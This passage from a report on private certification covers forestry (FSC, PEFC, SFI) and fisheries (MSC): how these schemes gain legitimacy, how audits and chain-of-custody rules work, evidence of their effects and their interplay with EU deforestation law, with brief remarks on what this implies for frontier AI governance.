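# Private certification and frontier AI: what forestry, fisheries and project finance show

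## How a private standard can gain authority without a government

Private certification is a form of regulation in which a body outside government writes rules for an industry and an outside auditor attests that a firm or product meets them. Firms join by choice, under pressure from customers, lenders or other firms. Private bodies have certified electrical appliances and hospitals this way for decades, and environmental and social groups have applied the method to timber, fish and coffee since the early 1990s. Researchers and legislators now ask whether it could also work for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

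### One plank, from forest to shop

Suppose a hardware shop sells a pine plank with the logo of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) on its wrapper. FSC is the standard-setter, which means it writes the rules that the logo stands for. Environmental groups, timber retailers and social organisations founded it in 1993, after governments had failed to agree on a global forest convention. Its principles cover land rights, workers' rights, relations with local communities, environmental impact and old-growth forest. Regional or national working groups turn these principles into requirements that an auditor can check on site.

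FSC does not inspect firms itself. Its guide for applicants, *Chain of custody certification*, explains that judging firms against its own standard would be a conflict of interest. The forest's owner instead hires a certifier, an independent auditing organisation, whose staff visit the forest and decide whether the people who run it meet the standard. The audited firm therefore pays its auditor, and Meidinger, Elliott and Oesten (2002) wrote in *Social and Political Dimensions of Forest Certification* that this raises doubts about even the most rigorous programmes.

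To contain that risk, FSC relies on accreditation, in which a higher body approves and supervises certifiers. Assurance Services International (ASI) has done this work for FSC since 2005, and FSC (2026) lists oversight of certifiers and integrity investigations among ASI's tasks. ASI can also suspend a certifier. FSC's *ASI suspends the accreditation of Russian Register* describes an unannounced check in India, after which ASI barred Russian Register from taking on new clients there for up to six months because it had not kept its work clearly impartial. The case shows that ASI does use this power, but it is harder to know how many biased audits go unnoticed.

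Wood passes through a sawmill and perhaps a wholesaler between the forest and the shop, and a dishonest firm at any point could swap in other timber. Chain-of-custody certification guards against this. Each company that makes, mixes, repackages or relabels the product needs its own certificate. It must track certified material through its plant, keep purchase and sales records, accept an annual audit, and meet basic labour rules, including a ban on child and forced labour. FSC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 1,678 forest certificates, covering 171.4 million hectares, and 68,037 chain-of-custody certificates, or about forty for every forest certificate.

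An FSC label may mean less than a shopper assumes. "FSC 100%" means that all the wood came from certified forests. "FSC Mix" allows a mill to add "controlled wood" from uncertified forests, provided that it has screened out five sources: illegal logging, logging that violates traditional or human rights, forests where management threatens high conservation values, forests being converted to plantations or other land uses, and forests with genetically modified trees. *Chain of Custody Certification*, from FSC's African office, explains the mill's bookkeeping. Under the credit system, a mill adds the volume of certified logs it buys to an account, after a deduction for waste, and subtracts whatever it sells under the Mix label. A plank with that label can therefore contain no certified wood, so long as the mill bought enough certified wood to match it. Under the percentage system, a mill that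 buys at least 70 per cent of its logs from certified forests may label every plank. A mill that buys a quarter of its logs from certified forests may state "FSC Mix 25%" on its invoices but may not use the label. FSC set the threshold to give mills a reason to buy more certified wood.

A shop usually needs only a licence to use the logo in its advertising, not a certificate, because the wood arrives finished and labelled. It needs a certificate if it sells to builders who will report the wood to a green-building programme.

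### Authority from the supply chain

This system relies on government power only through the ordinary contract and trademark law that protects the logo. The political scientist Benjamin Cashore named this type of system non-state market-driven governance. In *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002), he described systems that nongovernmental organisations build to spread responsible management practices. Their founders bypass state authority and use the market's supply chain to reward companies that comply and put pressure on those that do not.

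*Legitimizing Political Consumerism* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2006) identifies four features of this type of governance. First, the state does not use its sovereign power to compel compliance, so a firm can leave without risking a fine or prison. Second, authority comes from outside audiences (forest owners, campaigners, retailers, shoppers), who each decide whether to accept the scheme. Third, demand for the certified product passes up the supply chain from buyer to producer. Fourth, someone verifies that the producer meets the standard. *Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development* (Levin, Cashore and Koppell, 2009) lists five features, including two not in the earlier list: the rules address environmental and social problems, and the scheme has standing procedures through which a wide range of participants can learn and revise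 the rules.

Governments can still take part as forest owners, as buyers of paper and furniture, and as advisers on draft standards. But Cashore, Auld and Newsom point out that if a legislature required every landowner to hold an FSC certificate, nobody would need to study what landowners thought of FSC, because they would be obeying the law. High uptake (the share of an industry that a scheme covers) is therefore weak evidence of private authority until one knows why firms joined.

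### Three reasons to accept a private rule

A scheme that cannot compel anyone needs the people it depends on to see it as legitimate. Cashore distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy, following the sociologist Mark Suchman.

A private standard has pragmatic legitimacy when people support it out of self-interest. In the late 1990s the British home-improvement chain B&Q told its suppliers that it intended to buy only FSC-certified wood by the end of 1999. Swedish producers already had certificates, and British wood processors, who had not been the campaigners' original target, conformed to protect their market share. A standard has moral legitimacy when people judge that supporting it is right. Environmental groups back FSC for this reason, as do a few retailers who share their values.

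An organisation has cognitive legitimacy when people take it so much for granted that they can hardly imagine doing without it. Cashore, Auld and Newsom judged forest certification too young to tell whether it would reach that point. A more plausible example is Underwriters Laboratories, a private American body that sets safety standards for electrical appliances, since few people who buy an appliance ask why a private body has that role. By Meidinger and colleagues' account, it had been setting these standards for almost a century when forest certification began.

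Suchman's work implies that pragmatic support is the least durable of the three kinds. Cashore, Auld and Newsom partly disagree, arguing that a company that wants to stay in business may keep to a profitable scheme longer than to an admirable one. But the company will reconsider once the certificate becomes a burden. To prevent this, the scheme's managers can organise buyers' groups to increase demand for certified wood, which leaves the standard intact. If that fails, they can change the rules to suit producers, as FSC did when it altered its provisions on old-growth logging and developed special terms for small landowners. Each concession risks the moral support of the campaigners who gave the scheme its good name. Rival schemes face the opposite risk, because tightening rules to please retailers may alienate the timber companies that founded them.

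### From a niche to an accepted authority

Cashore later worked with Steven Bernstein, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, to turn these ideas into a sequence of three phases that a scheme might pass through (Bernstein and Cashore, 2007, *Can non-state global governance be legitimate?*). Levin and colleagues summarize the sequence step by step.

In the first stage, initiation, the firms that join are those that already meet most of the standard, those that campaigners have shamed or boycotted, and a few that like to move early. Demand for certified goods is still too weak to attract others, so the scheme remains niche.

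In the phase of building widespread support, the firms still outside the scheme are those for which compliance costs most. Without a price premium, they will not join unless the standard-setter relaxes its rules. If it refuses, industry associations may write easier standards, as happened in forestry, and the field splits. Competition, public attention and shared learning may later bring the rival standards closer together. Bernstein and Cashore see three possible outcomes: governments regulate, which ends the private scheme; the rivalry continues while firms look for ways to leave; or the scheme moves to the next phase.

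The last phase is political legitimacy, which Bernstein and Cashore define as a community's acceptance of "shared rule as appropriate and justified". Companies, campaigners and social groups now treat the scheme as the proper place to settle their disputes. They still argue about what the rules should contain, but no longer about whether to belong.

Self-interest alone cannot give a private scheme authority. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that an institution does not govern its members in any meaningful sense if they decide afresh each time whether to keep supporting it. Firms do this when they act only on what political scientists call a "logic of consequences", weighing costs and benefits. Bernstein and Cashore therefore hold that, as a scheme matures, its members have to adopt a "logic of appropriateness", asking what a participant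 in good standing ought to do. They expect this to happen through repeated dealings, exchange of expertise and joint work on the rules. Members can then raise the standard without fear that competitors will defect to a cheaper one.

One company's history gives the idea some support. Lawson and Cashore (2003), in *Company Choices on Sustainable Forestry Forest Certification*, found that JD Irving, a family-owned Canadian forest firm, joined FSC in the 1990s partly to answer critics of its logging and partly to stand out from its competitors. It then kept its commitment in the north-eastern United States but withdrew in the Canadian Maritimes, although the two regions have similar forests and ownership patterns. Lawson and Cashore trace the difference to the committees that drafted each regional standard. Those in the Maritimes attracted some of Irving's fiercest opponents, and the firm came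 to feel shut out by them. In the north-east, companies and environmental groups were already used to bargaining with each other. Irving had much the same commercial motive in both regions, but made opposite decisions depending on how it felt about the process. The case illustrates the argument but doesn't test it, because Lawson and Cashore drew some of their hypotheses from it.

A private scheme can also be useful without gaining full political legitimacy. It can survive as a strong niche, persist in a weak form, or merge with public authority. Levin and colleagues describe a further possibility, illustrated by the Gold Standard, a certificate for carbon projects. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 let rich countries meet part of their emission targets by paying for cuts in poorer ones, and critics complained that the projects brought few local benefits. The founders of the Gold Standard left the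 treaty as it was and certified projects that met stricter environmental and social criteria. A private standard that fills a gap in a public agreement may need much less independent authority than one that has to govern a whole industry.

### Certification, clubs and company policies

The theory so far concerns schemes like FSC, in which buyers press producers to comply and no single interest controls the rules. FSC gives environmental, social and business members one third of the votes each. Many private arrangements lack buyer pressure, shared control or both.

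In an industry club, the firms themselves write the rules. Grabs, Auld and Cashore (2020), in *Private regulation, public policy, and the perils of adverse ontological selection*, summarise the standard account, which comes from the political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski. Members take on costs that the law does not impose, and in return they share a good reputation. The club protects all of them from being named and shamed for the conduct of one. Its weakness is that a member can benefit from the shared reputation without bearing all the costs. Bowen (2019) notes that powerful companies both design the rules of such schemes and take part in them, and that management scholars have paid far more attention to whether this serves the parties' interests than to whether it is right.

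An industry club can become more like a certification scheme. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative, FSC's main American rival, began as a programme of the timber industry's trade association. Member companies could check their own records or have an industry group or an outsider do it. They reported to the association, which gave a panel of experts only combined figures. Retailers' preference for FSC wood pushed the programme towards tougher standards and outside audits, and conservation groups gained a say in its decisions.

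A company policy is a set of rules that one firm writes, interprets and amends for itself. Ha (2012), in *Literature Review on Voluntary Social and Environmental Standards and Governance*, classes this as self-regulation, along with groups of firms that regulate themselves, whereas Grabs and colleagues exclude single-firm rules from their definition of private regulation. Customers and journalists can criticise a firm that breaks its own policy, but there is no certificate to withdraw. In AI, the safety frameworks that developers publish are company policies, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, is closer to a club. Evidence from forestry applies to them only to the extent that outside buyers and auditors become involved.

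### Five schools, five verdicts

After three decades of research, scholars still disagree on what private regulation can achieve. Grabs and colleagues reviewed the literature and sorted it into five schools, which draw on much the same evidence.

| School | What its scholars examine | What they expect of private rules | What they ask of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated strategic behaviour | Costs and benefits for consumers, firms and certification bodies | Cautious optimism, mainly where poor information or poor coordination is the problem | Steering, and incentives such as public purchasing |
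| Learning and experimentalism | How companies and campaigners revise their aims by working together | Cautious optimism about the longer run | Coordination, though scholars differ on how much |
| Political institutionalism | Past conflicts and unequal resources among the parties | Scepticism | Depends on the aims of those in office |
| Global value chains and convention theory | Bargaining power between producers and buyers | Pessimism | Stronger intervention to share the gains |
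| Neo-Gramscian theory, after the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci | How dominant firms keep their position by winning consent | Pessimism | Little, unless a government questions the wider economic system |

Much of the disagreement depends on the type of problem. Scholars who study strategic behaviour expect firms to follow private rules without outside enforcement when every firm gains from a common standard. When compliance requires a sacrifice, each firm does better by leaving it to the others, and most of these scholars doubt that market demand alone will hold a large scheme together without some prospect of state action. Scholars who study learning reply that a firm's aims can change, so a company that has argued for a rule in public may find it hard to abandon the rule later. Luc Fransen, an institutionalist, doubts this, arguing that prolonged discussion between old opponents can harden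 their differences and that without outside pressure they may agree to disagree.

The two pessimistic schools look beyond how standards are negotiated. Studies of value chains often find that farmers and other small producers pay for certification while processors and retailers keep whatever premium the consumer pays. Neo-Gramscians see many schemes as small concessions that large firms make to ward off bigger challenges, and some add that the schemes give governments an excuse to withdraw. Cashore, Auld and Newsom are far more hopeful about certification, but they concede that a certificate from a body that environmental groups support makes it harder for those groups to criticise the holder or demand a law.

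Only the institutionalists changed their view much. They were cautiously optimistic at first and grew more critical as they followed particular schemes over the years, which gives their scepticism some weight. Grabs and colleagues did not try to judge which theory is best, and they left out studies that measure effects in the field. They do not think the five theories can simply be added together, because each defines the problem differently. They worry that officials will pick whichever theory fits their existing assumptions and never encounter objections based on the others.

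People now ask the same question about frontier AI because the developers wrote the first safety rules for their own models and have much of the expertise a regulator would need. A private standard with outside auditors might supply some of the missing control, as FSC tried to do when the forest convention failed. Some places, including California and the European Union, already have laws on advanced AI models in force, so a private scheme would have to work alongside public rules from the start.

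## Forests: the Forest Stewardship Council and its rivals

Forestry has the longest record of a private scheme that began because governments had made no rule and later had to operate alongside one. The European Union's deforestation law, which partly overlaps with FSC certification, is due to apply from 30 December 2026. The years before it show how much campaigners, retailers and auditors could achieve on their own.

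### From a failed treaty to a members' assembly

In the 1980s environmental groups in Europe and North America campaigned against the destruction of tropical rainforest, often by calling for timber boycotts. Many northern governments then sought a binding forest convention at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Southern governments disagreed over money and technology, and the delegates settled for a non-binding Statement of Forest Principles. Austria tried to act alone that year with a law requiring labels on tropical timber, but backed down after Malaysia and Indonesia objected that it discriminated against their exports. A private label avoided this problem because world trade rules apply to governments, so shops remain free to choose what they stock.

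Timber users, traders and campaigners began discussing a private scheme in 1990. They consulted people in ten countries over 18 months, and about 130 participants from 26 countries founded the FSC in Toronto in October 1993.

The founders disagreed about how much power to give business. At first economic members held a quarter of the votes, while social and environmental members shared the rest. In 1996 FSC gave each of the three groups its own chamber with a third of the votes, which it still has. Each chamber splits its votes equally between members from the global North and the global South. These shares stay the same however many members join, so the economic chamber would not gain weight if more timber companies joined. No chamber can pass a motion alone.

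These rules make it hard for one interest to take over FSC, but they also make the organization slow. Members debated 49 motions before the General Assembly in Panama City in October 2025. According to FSC, 36 reached a vote and 16 passed.

### How campaigns made a market

In the 1990s, demand for certified wood came mainly from retailers that wanted to stop campaigners from targeting them; few shoppers asked for it. In Britain, protests and boycotts over tropical timber led a number of companies to join the WWF 1995 Group, which the conservation organisation WWF had set up. Members promised to stop selling wood from badly managed forests by 1995. They then found they had no reliable way to identify such forests, which gave them a reason to support FSC. B&Q, whose demands on suppliers the previous section described, was a leading member.

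In the United States the main target was Home Depot, the largest home-improvement chain in the world. The Rainforest Action Network, a campaign group, organised protests at Home Depot stores from 1997. Some activists got hold of the code for the stores' intercoms and told customers which aisle held wood from old-growth forests. In August 1999 Home Depot announced that it would stop selling wood from endangered forests by the end of 2002 and would give preference to certified wood. Its rival Lowe's made a similar promise a year later.

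The campaign owed much of its success to targeting retail chains. Campaigners could not have picketed thousands of landowners and sawmills, but a well-known chain with hundreds of shops was easy to embarrass and could pass the demand to all its suppliers at once. But Home Depot and B&Q could influence only the producers who sold to them, and these were largely in Scandinavia and North America. A sawmill in the Amazon that supplied builders in São Paulo faced no pressure from them.

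### The industry's own labels

American timber companies had started an alternative before Home Depot gave way. Their trade association launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994. In Europe the main opponents were families who owned small plots. They thought FSC's rules were too costly for them and its voting system was weighted against landowners, and in 1999 they founded Pan European Forest Certification (PEFC).

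PEFC has since renamed itself the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification. Unlike FSC, it judges national schemes against a common benchmark and lets those that pass use its label. According to PEFC's *Statistics, facts & figures* (2025), 49 countries have endorsed national systems. SFI, the other main rival to FSC, has been endorsed by PEFC since 2005.

In theory, competition between labels could weaken or strengthen standards. Producers can shop for the easiest certificate, which pushes every scheme to loosen its rules, but buyers and campaigners can also compare certificates and refuse the weak ones, giving those schemes a reason to improve.

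The clearest evidence of an upward pull on standards comes from the British government's timber purchasing. In 2004 its expert advisers assessed five schemes and decided that FSC and the Canadian national standard proved timber to be both legal and sustainable, while PEFC and SFI proved only that it was legal. PEFC and SFI changed their rules, and the government accepted both in 2005. *Comparing forest certification schemes* (Overdevest 2010) found a similar mechanism in the wider contest. Environmental groups published side-by-side comparisons of the schemes, and the industry's programmes closed part of the gap in response. SFI's move to outside audits fits this pattern.

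FSC's rules remain stricter than SFI's where matching them would cost landowners most. SFI asks that a company's clear-cuts, areas where all the trees are felled at once, average no more than 120 acres (49 hectares). FSC's American standard limits the average to 40 acres in even-aged forests on the Pacific coast, and any single cut to 60 acres. Buyers can also relax their demands. Until 2016, LEED, the US Green Building Council's rating system for buildings, gave credit for certified wood only if it was FSC-certified. The council then let wood from other schemes, including SFI, qualify, which removed one of the better commercial reasons for American landowners to choose FSC.

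In *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, Robert Heilmayr and Eric Lambin (2016) compared FSC certification in Chile with an industry-led certificate endorsed by PEFC and a moratorium that timber companies had agreed with campaigners. All three aimed to stop firms from replacing natural forest with plantations. Heilmayr and Lambin estimated that the schemes reduced this clearing by 2 to 23 per cent, and that the ones that environmental groups had helped to design reduced it by more than the industry's own.

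On balance, rivalry between the schemes seems to have raised minimum standards. The industry schemes of 2026 are stricter than those of 1995, and FSC's concessions to producers were modest by comparison. But the improvement came when a large buyer or a campaign group examined the labels closely, which most buyers of wood never do.

### Where the certified forests are

FSC had certified about 165 million hectares by September 2012. The total was about 198 million in April 2019, based on FSC (2019), which lists 99.8 million hectares in Europe as 50.4 per cent of the total. The area passed 200 million and then fell sharply in 2022, when FSC suspended trade in certified wood from Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia had been among the countries with the most certified forest. FSC UK's *Facts and figures* (2025) puts the world total at 162.6 million hectares in October 2024.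 By the end of 2025 it had risen to 171.4 million, or about 4 per cent of the world's forests.

PEFC's total is larger, at 296.0 million hectares in December 2025, slightly down from 297 million a year earlier. SFI, a single scheme that PEFC endorses, accounts for 49 per cent of this area, with 116.3 million hectares in Canada and 28.6 million in the United States (PEFC 2025). Europe contributes 81.8 million hectares, and Asia and Oceania less than 18 million each.

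| End of 2025 | FSC | PEFC |
|---|---|---|
| Certified area, million hectares | 171.4 | 296.0 |
| Largest region | Europe | North America (161.3) |
| Africa, million hectares | 11.2 | 5.6 |
| Tropical area, million hectares | 13.5 | about 24 |
| Chain-of-custody certificates | 68,037 | 13,977 |

PEFC's tropical figure is the total for nine mostly tropical countries and territories. It includes plantations in Brazil, some of which lie outside the tropics.

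Many owners hold both certificates, so adding the two totals would count some forest twice. BM Certification's *Double certification FSC and PEFC* gives the two organisations' joint estimate of this overlap, about 95 million hectares in mid-2020. Textile Exchange's *Forest programs in 2024 (million hectares) and share of total forest area* counts the overlap only once and puts the area certified under at least one scheme at about 9.6 per cent of the world's forest in 2023 and slightly more in 2024.

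Campaigners set out to save tropical forests, but certification covers little of them. Only 8 per cent of FSC's certified area is tropical. The tropics have roughly 1.8 billion hectares of forest, of which FSC covers less than 1 per cent and both schemes together cover about 2 per cent at most. Growth has picked up in places. FSC Africa's *African impact* reports an 18 per cent increase on the continent in 2025, and Gabon now has more than 2.4 million certified hectares. At the same pace, certification would still take decades to reach a tenth of the tropical forest.

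Several causes lie outside the schemes' control. Most tropical timber stays in the country where it is cut and never reaches the retailers that have promised to buy certified wood. Certification also costs more where land rights are unclear and the forest service is weak, because the company has to supply the maps and records that a Swedish owner gets from the state. The largest obstacle is that logging is not the main cause of deforestation. The European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026) identifies the expansion of farmland as the main driver. Ranchers who clear land for cattle have no timber customers who could insist on a certificate.

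### What certification changes on the ground

The effect of a certificate is difficult to measure because the companies that apply for one are often already better managers. If researchers simply compared certified and uncertified forests, they would credit the scheme with differences that existed before certification. They therefore look for uncertified forests that resemble the certified ones, and where they have the data they also compare how each group changed over time.

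Allen Blackman, Leonard Goff and Marisol Rivera Planter (2018) used both methods in *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*, a study of FSC certification in Mexico. With data on deforestation, logging permits, terrain and local population for individual forest properties, they matched certified properties with similar uncertified ones and tested whether deforestation slowed more in the certified group after certification. They found no evidence that it did. Certification may have had no effect, or one too small for the data to show. The result might also reflect who had joined, since an owner who plans to sell timber for decades has little reason to turn the forest into pasture, certified or not.

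Daniela Miteva, Colby Loucks and Subhrendu Pattanayak (2015) found more favourable results in Indonesia. In *Social and environmental impacts of forest management certification in Indonesia*, they compared villages in certified logging concessions with matched villages in uncertified ones between 2000 and 2008, and estimated that FSC had reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points. Households near certified forests also depended about a third less on firewood and had fewer respiratory infections. But certified forests had more small gaps in the canopy.

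The strongest evidence concerns wildlife. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Joeri Zwerts, Elisabeth Sterck, Pita Verweij and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) used camera traps to compare seven FSC-certified logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with seven paired uncertified ones. The cameras took 1.3 million photographs of 55 mammal species. They recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified forests as in the uncertified ones, and mammals above 100 kilograms, including forest elephants and gorillas, 2.7 times as often. The uncertified forests had proportionally more rodents and other small species.

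Certification probably protects animals by limiting hunting. Loggers build roads, and hunters use them to reach animals that were once out of range. Certified companies in the region close old roads, check vehicles at gates, forbid workers to carry wild meat and supply other meat in the logging camps. Zwerts and colleagues had no photographs from before certification, so they cannot rule out that the certified companies' forests had more animals to begin with. The paired design makes this less likely, since neighbouring concessions have similar forest. Hunting pressure also explains why the difference was greatest among large animals, which hunters prefer and which breed slowly.

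FSC highlights a much broader study, in which Inoussa Boubacar and Yaya Sissoko used data on 70 countries from 2000 to 2021. According to FSC, they concluded that certification helps to maintain and increase forest cover, especially in lower-middle-income countries. National data are a weak basis for this claim. Certificates that cover a few per cent of a country's forest can hardly account for much of the change in national forest cover, and a government that protects its forests well may also attract certified companies.

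The Mexican and Congo Basin results are more consistent than they first appear. Certification can change how a company runs a forest it intends to keep, and a logging firm can readily control hunting. Certification protects forests far less against farmers and ranchers who want the land for something else.

### A certified company and illegal wood

Holzindustrie Schweighofer, an Austrian timber group that was the largest buyer of softwood in Romania, shows how a firm can hold a valid FSC certificate and still contribute to illegal logging. In 2015 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group in Washington, released undercover footage in which company staff appeared willing to accept illegally cut logs. The agency then published a long report on the company's suppliers. Schweighofer held FSC chain-of-custody certificates at the time. It denied knowingly buying illegal timber.

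WWF's German branch filed a complaint against Schweighofer with FSC, which appointed a panel of experts to investigate. The panel found against the company and recommended that FSC end its association with it. In December 2016 FSC's board put the company on probation instead, and environmental groups protested. The board ended the association in February 2017, and FSC later published the conditions under which Schweighofer could return.

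The auditors may not have missed anything they were supposed to check. A chain-of-custody certificate covers only the wood a company sells as certified, so if a mill also buys suspect logs and sells them without a label, that trade falls outside the audit. FSC had tried to address this weakness with a policy, first adopted in 2009, that lets it cut ties with a firm over conduct anywhere in its business, certified or not. The policy depends on someone bringing a case, and in Romania a campaign group with hidden cameras did so.

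A company that loses FSC's approval can also join its rival PEFC. FSC cut ties with the Indonesian group Asia Pulp & Paper in 2007 and with APRIL, another Indonesian pulp producer, in 2013, both over the destruction of natural forest. In December 2025, PEFC listed both groups among its international stakeholder members, along with HS Timber Group, formerly Schweighofer. Membership is not certification, but it weakens the threat of exclusion, FSC's most serious penalty.

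FSC has since changed its approach to prevention and punishment. Its Remedy Framework sets out how a company can return after repairing past environmental and social harm, and at a forum FSC held in Jakarta in June 2025, affected communities asked for faster progress. FSC also checks whether the volumes one firm reports selling match what the next firm reports buying. Russian timber remains a particular worry, and FSC describes extra checks in China and Türkiye to keep it out of certified supply chains. FSC Trace, a platform that follows products from forest to shelf, opened in 2025, but at that year's General Assembly members agreed only to evaluate whether to require all certificate holders to track volumes digitally.

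### What a certificate counts for in law

Governments have used forest certificates in several ways, and give them the most weight in public purchasing. Under Britain's rules for central government, a supplier could prove that its timber was legal and sustainable by showing a certificate from an approved scheme, while a supplier without one had to assemble its own evidence. EU procurement law lets public buyers ask for a label but requires them to accept equivalent proof, so governments bound by it cannot reserve contracts for FSC alone.

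In 2018 Gabon's president announced that every logging concession in the country would need an FSC certificate by 2022. Not all of them met the deadline, and FSC certificates cover 2.4 million of the country's more than 20 million hectares of forest. A government that orders companies to join a private scheme still needs the means to act against those that do not.

Lars Gulbrandsen argues in *Dynamic governance interactions* (2014) that states responded differently to certification in forestry and in fisheries, and that both responses strengthened the private programmes. European law has since complicated the relationship between states and these programmes.

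The EU Timber Regulation, which applied from March 2013, banned illegally harvested wood from the EU market. It also required whoever first sold timber there to exercise due diligence by gathering information on its origin, assessing the risk that it was illegal and reducing that risk. A certificate could count in the risk assessment if the scheme checked compliance with the law, but the only full proof of legality was a FLEGT licence, which an exporting country's government issued under an agreement with the EU, or a permit under the treaty on trade in endangered species.

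Its successor, the EU Deforestation Regulation of 2023, covers wood, cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, soy and rubber, so it reaches the farm products that drive most deforestation, which a timber label could not cover. The law bars a product from the EU market unless the land it came from has not been deforested since 31 December 2020, the producer obeyed the laws of the country concerned, and a due diligence statement covers the product. For wood, the harvest must also not have degraded the forest. Companies must supply the coordinates of the plots where the goods were produced. A FLEGT licence still proves legality, according to the guide *EU Regulation on Deforestation-free Products (EUDR)*, but it does not show that the wood is deforestation-free.

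EU legislators first set the starting date for December 2024 and have since postponed it twice, by a year each time. The European Commission now gives the dates as 30 December 2026 for most companies and 30 June 2027 for most micro and small operators. Small firms that the Timber Regulation already covered must comply from the earlier date, so the extra six months will not help most small timber importers. Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) still gave December as the start on 30 October 2026. The Timber Regulation will continue to apply for three more years to wood harvested before 29 June 2023 that reaches the market after the new law applies, according to Preferred by Nature's *EUDR info*.

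The requirements have become lighter too. Since the December 2025 amendment, only the first company to place a product on the EU market has to file a due diligence statement, and later buyers mostly just keep records. Legislators also removed books and other printed matter from the list of products. The Commission then decided not to propose further changes to the main text, and in July 2026 it adopted a revised product list and the final version of its guidance (European Commission, *EUDR*, 2026).

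The European Commission's *Guidance document for the regulation on deforestation-free products* (2026) rejects the "green lanes" that certification bodies and companies had requested, under which certified goods would pass with fewer checks. A certificate may support a company's risk assessment, but the company must still exercise due diligence and is liable if it fails to do so. The Commission advises firms not to treat assurances from a scheme or its auditors as conclusive on their own, and to consider the views of trade unions, smallholders and campaign groups where they are available. It bases this caution on earlier studies that found weak transparency, uneven enforcement and chain-of-custody systems open to fraud.

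Chain-of-custody certification also usually traces a product back only one step, to the previous company that held it, whereas the new law requires tracing it to the plot of land it came from. Several schemes let mills mix certified wood with other material, as FSC does under its "FSC Mix" label. Under the law, importers need evidence on every part of the product and may not mix in material of unknown origin.

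The EU law also makes certificates less valuable for most of the land that now holds them. Companies that buy only from countries the EU classes as low-risk do not have to do a risk assessment unless they learn of a problem. The low-risk list includes the EU's own members, Canada and the United States, where most certified forest lies. Certificates are more useful for wood from Brazil, Indonesia or Malaysia, which are not on the list, but the schemes cover much less forest there.

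FSC and PEFC have responded by selling help with compliance. FSC UK's *The latest EUDR updates* (2026) describes an add-on to the normal certificate that auditors can check against the law's requirements, together with country risk assessments and the tracing platform. FSC is revising the add-on to match the amended law. PEFC has its own version, and Wood Central's *More Than 7 Per Cent of the World's Forests Are Now PEFC-Certified* reports that a Cambodian rubber company received the country's first such certificate. The same article reports that the EU also relies on private certifiers under its renewable-energy law, which accepts certificates from recognised schemes as proof that wood fuel meets the rules. The Commission has recognised a PEFC scheme for this purpose, and 109 companies obtained a certificate within six months.

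The Commission plans something more modest for the deforestation law, a public repository of certification schemes that should open before the end of December 2026. Importers and inspectors will be able to look up what each scheme covers, using information that the schemes' owners supply.

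## Fisheries: the Marine Stewardship Council

Unlike a forest company, which controls the land it cuts, a fishing company shares fish stocks with every other fleet that can reach them. Governments decide how much each fleet may catch, so certifiers must judge public management as well as private conduct. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which runs the leading label for wild-caught fish, borrowed its basic design from FSC but left out the members' assembly.

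### A charity without members

In 1992 Canada closed its Newfoundland cod fishery after the stock collapsed, and large buyers of white fish began to worry about supply. Unilever was then one of the world's largest seafood processors. *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013) reports that the company wanted to buy all its fish from sustainable sources by 2005. Unilever and WWF founded MSC in 1997. Over two years, environmental groups, academics, seafood companies and retailers drew up the criteria. MSC became independent of its founders in 1999 and first let a fishery use its logo in March 2000.

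The founders thought FSC's chambers and assemblies too slow and too political, so they chose a charity run by a board of trustees, with no voting members. After early complaints that outsiders had little say, MSC added a technical board and a stakeholder council, both of which only advise. MSC's *Annual Report 2025-26* lists nine trustees, and a Stakeholder Advisory Council whose members come from fishing companies, conservation groups, governments and universities. The board can move faster than FSC's assembly. But a conservation group that dislikes the standard cannot vote it down, so disputes that FSC's members would settle in their chambers tend to become objections to particular fisheries.

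MSC has also come to depend on licence fees from companies that use its logo. These fees supplied 7 per cent of its budget in 2006 and 49 per cent in 2011, by Christian and colleagues' figures, and 93 per cent of its £36.9 million income in 2025-26. In *The effectiveness of private food governance for sustainability*, Fuchs and Kalfagianni (2010) argue that a rule-setter that relies on outside donors is more open to their preferences. MSC has largely escaped that problem, but it now earns more when shops sell more labelled fish, which gives it a reason to want large fisheries in the scheme.

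### One assessment, step by step

An applicant for the label, such as an association of trawler owners, hires a certifier, which MSC calls a conformity assessment body, and usually begins with a confidential trial run known as a pre-assessment. Many applicants go no further. *Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers* (Gutiérrez, Valencia and colleagues, 2012) reports that 447 fisheries had asked for a pre-assessment since 1997 and that certifiers had advised 55 per cent of them not to continue. Public records therefore understate how often fisheries fall short of the standard. At the end of 2017, according to *Small is beautiful, but large is certified*, 210 fisheries held certificates and only 44 had failed a full assessment.

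If the association goes ahead, the certifier's experts judge the fishery under three principles: the health of the fish stock, the effect of fishing on the ecosystem, and the quality of management. MSC divides these into 28 performance indicators, each scored out of 100. A fishery fails if it scores below 60 on any indicator or averages below 80 under any principle. If the trawlers score 95, 90, 85 and 60 on a principle with four equally weighted indicators, they average 82.5 and pass that principle, but they must accept a "condition", a binding promise to raise the 60 to 80 within five years. They can use the label in the meantime. MSC allows this because it sees the move from 60 to 80 as the improvement the scheme exists to produce.

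Independent scientists review the draft, and the certifier publishes its decision. A certificate lasts five years, with an audit each year. Christian and colleagues cite MSC's estimate that most assessments cost between US$15,000 and US$120,000, which the fishery pays to a certifier it chooses. Processors and traders need chain-of-custody certificates, as they do for timber. Chain-of-custody certification can fail too. In a 2011 DNA test of 36 samples sold as MSC-certified toothfish, three were another species.

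Anyone who took part in the assessment may object within 15 working days of the final draft report. In August 2010 MSC cut the maximum fee for an objection from £15,000 to £5,000, as SeafoodSource reported in *MSC reduces cost cap on objections*. The cost still led the Danish Society for Nature Conservation to withdraw its objection to a mussel fishery.

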